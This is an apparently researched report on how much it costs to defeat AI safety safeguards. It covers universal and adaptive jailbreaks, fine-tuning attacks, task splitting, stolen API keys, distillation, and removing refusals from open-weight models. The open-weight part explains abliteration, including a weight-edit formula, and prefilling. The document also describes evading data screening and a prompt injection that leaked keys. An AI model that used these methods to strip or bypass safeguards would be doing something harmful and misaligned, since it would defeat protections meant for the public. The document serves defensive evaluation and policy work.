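**expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works**

The estimate goes up if the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas. By this measure, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. Biology is an exception, because random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI found that varying the assumptions behind the estimate changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

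The $14,000 is a lower bound, not an observed price. FAR.AI's random search found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated, with 95% confidence, that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost at least $14,200 if one exists. The number is the same for both models, and for biology on the two weaker ones, because it depends mostly on how long FAR.AI searched. The true cost by this method could be $15,000 or $1 million, and a better method could cost much less.

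A better method may well exist, because FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks cost too much to run across thousands of combinations, and acknowledge that they work best against the models that resist fixed attacks.

The test's other limits matter less for the ranking. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The test covered ordinary chat but not agents.

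FAR.AI used the test to set a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI recommends filtering requests and answers, and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity. Passing proves little, because the standard leaves out the strongest attacks. Failing is more informative, because it means the model is vulnerable to known or easily found attacks that its competitors already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

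### The weakest comparable model

FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest leading models, and its own prices illustrate this. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon and would accept any of the four models could choose the cheapest to break, Grok 4.5, at $102.

| Change | Cheapest model to break | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grok 4.5 | $102 |
| Anthropic makes Claude ten times harder to break | Grok 4.5 | $102 |
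| xAI brings Grok up to Claude's level | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 |
| xAI and Google both reach Claude's level | Any of the four | At least $14,200 |

The two companies with the weakest safeguards could together raise this attacker's price more than a hundredfold, while Anthropic and OpenAI cannot raise it at all. (The table leaves out downloadable models, fine-tuning access and stolen accounts, any of which might be cheaper still.)

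The argument depends on the models being good substitutes. In July, the security company F5 Labs (2026) found that the latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on its capability measure, while their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. Based on those scores, an attacker gives up fairly little capability by switching to a poorly defended model. But a month later, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability. An attacker who needs the most capable model therefore still has to get past Anthropic's safeguards.

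Biology fits the argument worst, since none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal biology jailbreak, even on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's graders missed a third of the real successes in biology, though, so they may have missed a few universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that biological misuse is among the best-defended areas.

Each refused attempt on a new service gives another company a chance to notice the attacker, and FAR.AI describes a race between finding a weak model and being caught. How often companies catch the attacker first is unknown, but they would do so more often if they shared what they saw.

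The weakest model can change within months. xAI says its later Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of LatchBio's test, which measure whether a model refuses hidden hazards and completes routine work. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* have since placed Grok 4.7 High third for security, with a score of 93. Neither result measures what FAR.AI's attacks would cost against the newer models, but xAI seems to have caught up quickly once it tried. That is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that more capable models were hardly any more robust than others (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relationship). The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts in.

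### Attackers who adapt

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested what FAR.AI left out. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used a downloadable AI model with no safeguards of its own to attack three Claude models. The attacking model worked through 7,826 harmful requests without human help, using ordinary access to the Claude models. In the strongest attacks, it read each refusal and rewrote the prompt.

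Fixed attacks almost never worked. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5, which agrees well with FAR.AI's result. The adaptive search did much better, breaking Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of requests and Fable 5 on 5.0%. Most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, so adapting took little extra effort.

Franco also tried a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback. Pooled with the adaptive search, the success rates were 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Robustness does not automatically improve from one version to the next, though Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase.

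Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning nothing to 44% of the attempts. Among the attempts it did answer, the adaptive search succeeded about as often as it did on Opus 4.8 (9.7% against 10.1%). Empty replies are a good defence against attackers, but they are a problem for customers if harmless requests get them too.

The best public figures for the newest models come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and pays people to attack them in open contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons.

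| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The gap between OpenAI and Google here is about two- to fourfold, far smaller than the gap between their models in FAR.AI's test. The models and attacks differ from those in FAR.AI's test, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Google has caught up. The results do show that the best-defended models still fail in the most dangerous domains, often enough that a patient attacker would expect to see a failure.

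### Why the figures disagree

Depending on the kind of test, a reader could conclude that the best models have not been broken, that they fail a few times in a hundred, or that experts always break them.

| Test | Attacker | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Software with fixed attacks, plus one expert's picks | One attack that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | None on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
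| Cunningham and colleagues | Paid outsiders | One technique that works on more than five of eight weapons questions | One in 1,736 hours |
| Franco | An AI that rewords requests, often after reading refusals | One harmful answer | 2.7% to 8.2% of attempts |
| Gray Swan | Single-message and longer jailbreak attacks | One break | 1.4% to 6.2% of attempts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own experts | One technique that works across many harmful requests | Every system it tested |

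Success depends a lot on the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the FAR.AI expert's picks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of random picks. Of the 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, nearly three quarters never broke anything. The other 1,179 averaged about 133 breaks each.

The UK institute's experts are at the far end of this range. They broke one model in ten minutes using a flaw that was already public, but needed seven hours and a new technique to break another. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Seven hours is still little work for any group with access to such an expert.

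Time is an unreliable measure of cost because the total depends on whose hours are counted. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the 30 hours spent on the one serious finding against Anthropic's final system come to $1,500. But the testers as a group spent 1,736 hours, or about $87,000, and an attacker can't know in advance who will succeed. For someone of average skill in that group, $87,000 is the better guide.

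What counts as a successful jailbreak matters just as much. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post on OpenAI's published results, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of hacking jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's own test, and that Astra refused 91.5%. FAR.AI found no universal hacking jailbreak for Sol. Both Sol results can be true, since an attack that gets one answer may fail on the next request, and OpenAI may well have used stronger attacks.

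The difference is large for a plan that needs many answers. Suppose someone needs 100 answers about biology from GPT-6.2 Astra and each attempt has a 2.9% chance of success. That takes about 3,400 attempts, and if monitors flag 5% of them, as in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, the developer gets around 170 warnings. With a universal jailbreak that works three times in four, the same person needs about 130 attempts and triggers six or seven warnings. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects much better when the developer also watches accounts and bans people.

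Success rates can also hide how much effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that the same number of attempts can take orders of magnitude more computing with one method than with another. It proposes measuring the computing used instead. That would make automated attacks easier to compare, but it would leave out the skilled human time that breaking the best-defended models seems to require.

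Judges also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Franco used five AI models from different companies as judges and counted an answer as harmful if at least four agreed that it was. Under that rule, attackers succeeded against Fable 5 on 2.7% of attempts. With the same answers, the figure would have been 4.5% if one judge had been enough and 0.8% if all five had to agree.

Finally, the tests cover different kinds of requests. Franco's include copyright infringement, insults and bad financial advice along with malware and dangerous instructions. The highest rate for any topic was 46%, for psychological manipulation on Fable 5.1, while both Fable models stayed near 1% on hacking. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe detect only weapons content, so they would not flag most of Franco's requests. A developer that concentrates its defences on mass-casualty weapons can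 therefore do badly on a broad test even if its model is well protected against the misuse that would kill the most people.

Even a careful figure goes out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards.

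## Other routes to a closed model's abilities

Someone who can't jailbreak a closed model may still get its help in another way. They can retrain the model through the provider's fine-tuning service, split a harmful task into parts that look harmless, use a stolen account, or try to get into a programme that gives approved professionals fewer restrictions. A company with enough computing power can train a copy on the model's answers, and a very capable hacker might steal the weights.

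Some of these routes make a jailbreak unnecessary, while others only make one easier to attempt. A more robust model would help only against the second kind.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main defences | Does resistance to jailbreaks help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | A paying account and a small set of training examples | Screening the examples, checking the retrained model's answers, limiting who can fine-tune | A little, perhaps |
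| Splitting the task | Enough expertise to divide the work and reassemble it | Reviewing whole accounts, sharing warnings between companies | Only for parts that still look harmful |
| Stolen or fraudulent accounts | A thief, a reseller or a false identity | Linking related accounts, checking identity | Yes, because the safeguards still apply |
| Vetted-user programmes | An approved user's access, or a convincing pretence | Strict checks and narrow permissions | Little, because these users face fewer safeguards |
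| Copying from answers | Many accounts, and the means to train a model | Bans, limits on volume, hiding the model's reasoning | For hidden reasoning, but not for ordinary answers |
| Stealing the weights | A break-in or an insider, plus hardware to run the model | Computer and physical security | No |

### Retraining the model through its provider

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, for example to teach it a firm's house style. The customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could use such a service to remove a model's refusals. The researchers, several of them at FAR.AI, attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

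The researchers trained each model on harmful questions paired with full answers. In the most effective version, each question came with a jailbreak prompt, so the model learned to answer harmful questions when that prompt was present. The researchers then used the same prompt after training. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened training data for harmful material, but Google's service did not. The researchers evaded this screening by hiding the harmful examples among harmless ones.

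Murphy and colleagues scored the retrained models on 60 harmful requests, from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one. The strongest attacks scored 0.8 or more. Several well-known jailbreaks, used without retraining, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. The attack on GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in all, including ten minutes of an engineer's time.

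The retrained models kept most of their general ability. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, got worse. This is indirect evidence about harmful ability, because the harmful answers were not scored for correctness.

Resistance to jailbreaks may help somewhat against this fine-tuning attack. The prompts that worked best on the original models also tended to do the most damage when the researchers trained with them, so fixing a model's weakness to a prompt might also make the attack less effective. But that pattern rests on few data points. A separate classifier looks more promising, since retraining the main model doesn't change it. Linear probes could be less reliable because they depend on the main model's activations, which fine-tuning alters.

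It is unclear whether the three companies have since changed who can fine-tune their models, or whether the attack would work on a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family, so even in 2025 the attack did not give access to Anthropic's most advanced abilities. A company can block this attack on its most dangerous model by not offering fine-tuning for it, but it then loses the customers who wanted to adapt that model.

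### Splitting the work

An attacker can split a fraud campaign into ordinary requests for a website, some letters, a translation and a spreadsheet of names. Honest customers ask for these every day, so a model given one request at a time has little basis for refusing. The attacker can also divide the work between models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one that will do them.

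Attackers do use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Anthropic caught hackers in China using Claude. They had one AI agent divide the work of probing and breaking into networks among many others. Neither case shows that the attackers split the work to hide its purpose, since they may have done it for speed or convenience.

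Splitting a task into separate questions works better the more the attacker knows, because they have to decide which questions to ask and then fit the answers together. An experienced programmer can do this for malicious software. A novice who wants a model to plan a biological attack usually can't, because they don't know how to plan one themselves, and asking for the plan reveals their purpose. Robust refusals are therefore more useful against novices than against experts.

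A developer can look for the pattern across an account's history, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed, but if a user sends the pieces to three companies, no company sees all of them. Sharing warnings would help only if at least one piece looked suspicious enough to report.

### Someone else's account

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the key's owner. Owners sometimes leave keys exposed in public code or phone apps, and criminals search for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. These requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

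Buying access from such people is risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold customers discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent their requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords to sell to other resellers.

A stolen account leaves the model's safeguards in place, so the model will refuse the thief whatever it would have refused the owner. But a ban is less of a deterrent to the thief, who would lose only an account that belonged to someone else. The model's own robustness therefore matters more, because bans and identity checks offer less protection.

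Spreading requests over many accounts also hides them. In the earlier example, someone who wanted 100 biology answers from GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 3,400 attempts and triggered around 170 warnings. If they made four attempts from each of 850 accounts, the total number of warnings would be the same. But with a 5% chance of a warning per attempt, four accounts in five would have none, and only about 12 would have more than one. A developer that investigated only repeat offenders would miss nearly all of it. (This assumes that each request can stand alone, without a long conversation.)

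Four attempts per account is realistic. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a July 2026 campaign in which OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four per user.

Developers counter this copying by finding accounts that belong together. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI bans whole networks at once, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. But Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts used for copying, others replaced them within hours, and that one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

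Stricter identity checks would raise the price of new accounts, but criminals already get around such checks on other services. Anthropic found one group that sent victims to a lookalike website, had them complete a real identity check there, and captured the verified session.

### Programmes for trusted users

Security researchers and biologists need some of the help that developers withhold from the public, so some developers offer approved users a version with fewer restrictions. Redwood's plan for a separate biology service relies on the same idea. An impostor who gains this access has less need for a jailbreak.

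Criminals have started trying other routes to closed models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed the vendor's API keys for several providers. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

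A more jailbreak-resistant Claude would not have protected those keys. The vendor's system obeyed a stranger's instructions, which is prompt injection, and the vendor could have prevented the theft by keeping the keys out of that system's reach. The case shows that determined criminals see restricted access as worth stealing. It is only weak evidence that the programmes are secure, because an impostor who got in and asked for ordinary professional help would be hard to notice.

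Developers can limit the damage by approving people for particular kinds of work. A security tester, for example, doesn't need unrestricted answers about viruses that infect people.

### Training a copy

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's answers. Developers use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. To copy a competitor's model, a company sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy can learn the original's skills without its refusals.

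In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of doing this since at least late 2024. They say that one of them, Moonshot AI, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests of weapons and hacking requests. If the agencies are right, its resistance did not prevent the copying, and there is little reason to expect it would, because Moonshot wanted skills such as software engineering and mathematics, which Anthropic sells to anyone. LawAI points out that most of what copiers collect is output that a legitimate customer could get.

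Some groups that copy closed models do use jailbreaks. A White House memo, reported by ASIS International, accuses Chinese groups of using them to expose proprietary information. The most valuable such information may be the long reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI shows customers a summary of this reasoning and keeps the full text encrypted.

In the July campaign, attackers used manipulative inputs to get OpenAI's models to reproduce that hidden reasoning in readable form. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they did not break the encryption or enter a database. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no evidence for the link.

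Robustness to crafted inputs matters directly when copiers try to extract a closed model's reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained small models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore makes copies worse, though copiers can still train on the summaries and answers.

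Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

For ordinary answers, the defence has to limit how much one organisation can collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods have cut the data copiers obtain by 90% to 99%. A large campaign could still collect a lot. According to Just Security, the Chinese company MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges with Claude. If only 1% to 10% of those had got through, MiniMax would still have had between 130,000 and 1.3 million. For comparison, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* put DeepSeek's entire campaign at just over 150,000 exchanges.

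The US agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers without knowing it.

Companies can copy a closed model's abilities by training another model on millions of its recorded answers. A person planning a single attack has no use for that many answers, and benefits from copying only if a company lets others download its copy.

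### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything that the user of a downloadable model can, including training away its refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks is no defence against this, so the developer has to rely on ordinary security: giving few people access, monitoring closely and protecting its machines well.

The attackers in the cases above did not get that far. Anthropic says the thieves took API keys from its customers and never compromised its own systems, and OpenAI says much the same about the July campaign. These accounts would not include a theft that nobody detected.

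The size of the weight files gives some protection. A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill a terabyte. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the model would take more than eleven days. Without such a limit, size is not much of an obstacle. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider.

### What attackers have actually done

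The AI companies' threat reports describe individual cases, so they can't show how often attackers need a jailbreak, though attackers rarely seem to need one for propaganda and fraud.

Anthropic banned an account that it traced to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably Chinese, that made comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. A political campaign or a local paper might make the same requests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation whose operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and mainly used it to write reports to their superiors.

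When a model refused, people often changed the request or did the work elsewhere. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on wider covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator whose activity was not limited to one AI model.

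Others gave a false reason for asking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who posed as experts when they used Gemini. A successful pretext is a jailbreak in the broad sense, but it takes far less effort than the attacks FAR.AI priced.

Hacking is harder to judge, because Anthropic describes what the attackers did with Claude in more detail than how they persuaded it to help. In one case, Russian spies had AI agents watch for security products that detected their malware and rewrite it until it passed unnoticed. (Microsoft separately described part of this operation, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026.)

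All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and attributes this to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was also unavailable for part of the period, after Anthropic withdrew it, and some misuse may have gone undetected. If the safeguards were the reason, the hackers used less capable Anthropic models instead. Better protection for Fable and Mythos would not have stopped the attacks, because the other models were good enough for the hackers to break into dozens of organisations.

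All this evidence is seriously biased. A company sees misuse only on its own service, and mostly the misuse it catches, and then chooses what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are not typical. Its separate analysis of accounts banned for malicious hacking covered only the 832 it knew enough about to assess. Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from outside investigators, so its own monitoring had apparently missed it.

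The reports could be biased in either direction. They may leave out the most skilled attackers, because a jailbreak good enough to fool the model may also fool the monitors. They may also leave out requests for ordinary emails, which attract no attention and could be very numerous. Google has a somewhat wider view, because its security staff also investigate break-ins at other organisations, whichever AI model the attackers used. It has reported the first case it knows of in which an attacker had an exploit, probably developed with AI, for a previously unknown software flaw.

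### Why closing the easy route can still help

Many people who would copy a jailbreak from a forum wouldn't buy stolen credentials or prepare a training set. Anyone who uses these other routes has to take more steps and leaves more evidence. A fine-tuning customer gives the provider a payment record and a file of examples. Use of a stolen key can show up as a strange charge on its owner's bill. Copying a model on a useful scale takes so many requests that companies can detect it from the traffic alone.

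Refusals can also reduce harm even when they don't stop someone. The propagandist in the Central African Republic kept publishing, but Claude did not help put named people in danger.

This reply is weaker where one skilled person can sell the result to many others. Most buyers of stolen accounts couldn't have stolen them. AI is also making some skills less rare. The hacktivist with the stolen keys worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which Anthropic says would previously have taken a team. So for hacking, closing the easiest route may delay attackers more than it deters them.

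Jailbreak resistance should help more against a novice who wants a biological weapon and needs the model to supply the expertise. Splitting the task requires knowledge the novice doesn't have, stolen accounts leave the refusals in place, and copying a model or stealing its weights is far beyond what one person can do. The worrying exception is fine-tuning, which in 2025 could remove a model's refusals for about $50. A developer that spends money making its best model very hard to jailbreak may get little protection from it if customers can fine-tune the model with weak checks.

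## Whether safeguards survive when the attacker holds the weights

A company that finds customers fine-tuning its closed model to stop refusing harmful requests can screen their training data more strictly or stop offering fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, and can't monitor users, ban them or repair their copies. The developer can publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, but, as Casper and colleagues point out, users can easily switch it off. That leaves only the safeguards built into the weights, which an attacker can change.

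### Three ways to remove a refusal

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later, is much shorter and leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

The best-known way to remove a model's safeguards is to fine-tune it on examples in which it answers harmful questions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several such experiments. One group undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another group needed only about a hundred examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a cheaper case, in which researchers used ten examples and spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It concludes that restricting open weights doesn't address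 the real problem, since closed models have the same weakness. That seems too quick, because only the provider of a closed model can still fix the weakness after release.

A second method, abliteration, needs no training. When a model processes a request that it is about to refuse, its activations differ in a consistent way from those for an ordinary request. Someone with the weights can run the model on a hundred or so harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction *r* that is linked to refusal. The attacker then edits some of the model's weights to ignore that direction:

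**W′ = W(I − α r rᵀ)**

Here *W* is a table of weights, *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged, and *r rᵀ* picks out the part of a signal that lies along *r*. With α = 1 the edit removes exactly that part, and a larger α subtracts too much.

The third method, prefilling, does not change the weights. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and a refusal usually appears in the first few. Whoever runs the model can write those first words, for example "Sure, here are some ideas", and let the model continue. An answer that starts helpfully is likely to continue that way.

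Many attackers don't need any of these methods, because they can use a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

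### Training a model to resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to make refusals, or the removal of dangerous knowledge, survive fine-tuning. Three methods come up repeatedly in the tests:

- RepNoise trains the model so that harmful material produces something close to random noise in its activations, which should leave less for an attacker to recover.
- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the model stays safe after them.
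- SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning backfire. It arranges the weights so that training on harmful answers pushes against ordinary ability, and an attacker who persists ends up with a broken model.

The first results looked strong. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. TAR's developers tried 28 attacks and claimed that their model resisted them for up to 5,000 steps, where a step is one update to the weights after a small batch of examples.

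Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran these tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the original without RepNoise. TAR also failed under different random orderings. Equally minor changes could also break a defence, such as using different software for the same attack, slightly altering the training schedule, or using a new prompt format in the final test.

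This is a serious problem for the defender, because an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best copy. Qi and colleagues think such methods may still make attacks harder for some attackers, but they want narrower claims, like those made for safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

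*TamperBench* cites a review that found the same gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* itself tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Jailbreak-tuning, which also worked through closed providers' fine-tuning services, was usually the most damaging.

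All of this assumes the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead tried abliteration and prefilling on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These attacks raised the success rate on protected models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests.

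| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

SEAM gave little protection against an attacker who never triggered its self-destruction. TAR did better here, but abliteration beat it 83% of the time in another of the paper's experiments, which used the same model and the BeaverTails requests. The 26% may therefore depend on how the defender trains TAR.

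The abliteration figures somewhat overstate an attacker's likely success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Using only the ten versions that did best on a separate set of requests still achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate.

Kuo and colleagues also tried a fix that simulates abliteration during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Google model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. The best combination of defences they tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama still failed against 43% of fine-tuning attempts and 67% of abliteration attempts. The later conference version, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that these defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

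*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found the same weakness in three other models. One had a self-destructing safeguard, and another, SafeLM, had safety built in from pretraining. Both gave many more harmful answers after the attacker suppressed refusals, or combined a malicious system message (standing instructions before the conversation) with prefilling. SafeLM's result suggests that starting safety training early isn't enough if the model still learns safety as a habit of behavior.

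Resistance to tampering can also make a model worse for everyone else. Before any attack, Kuo and colleagues' TAR model scored 47% on the MMLU exam, where the unprotected model scored 68%. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, built this cost into their measure. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, tested each one every 100 steps, and added up the following score over the whole attack:

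**score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)**

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average on general exams. The TAR model came last, averaging 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. It got only about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing among four answers would give 25%, so it had more or less stopped working. That is fine if it affects only attackers, but the MMLU result suggests that honest users would also get a less capable model. The best of the three defences scored 0.321, barely more than an undefended Llama at 0.316.

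Microsoft's small Phi-3 model ranked first, although it had no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suspect its carefully constructed training data may be the reason, which would fit the results of leaving dangerous material out of training altogether.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

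1. A keyword search checked every document. If it contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, it stayed in. Over 90% of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged to be about hazardous biology.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and threw out everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but they saw no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

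The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a standard set of multiple-choice questions about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version.

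O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's activations when harmful subjects come up.

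The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. It used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training. The experiment shows that filtering beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but not that it would stop a group willing to spend $10,000 attacking a model of this size. Such a group would also need suitable documents, and someone who can choose them well probably already knows a good deal of biology. The warning about developers who test their own defences applies here too, though O'Brien and colleagues published their models for others to attack.

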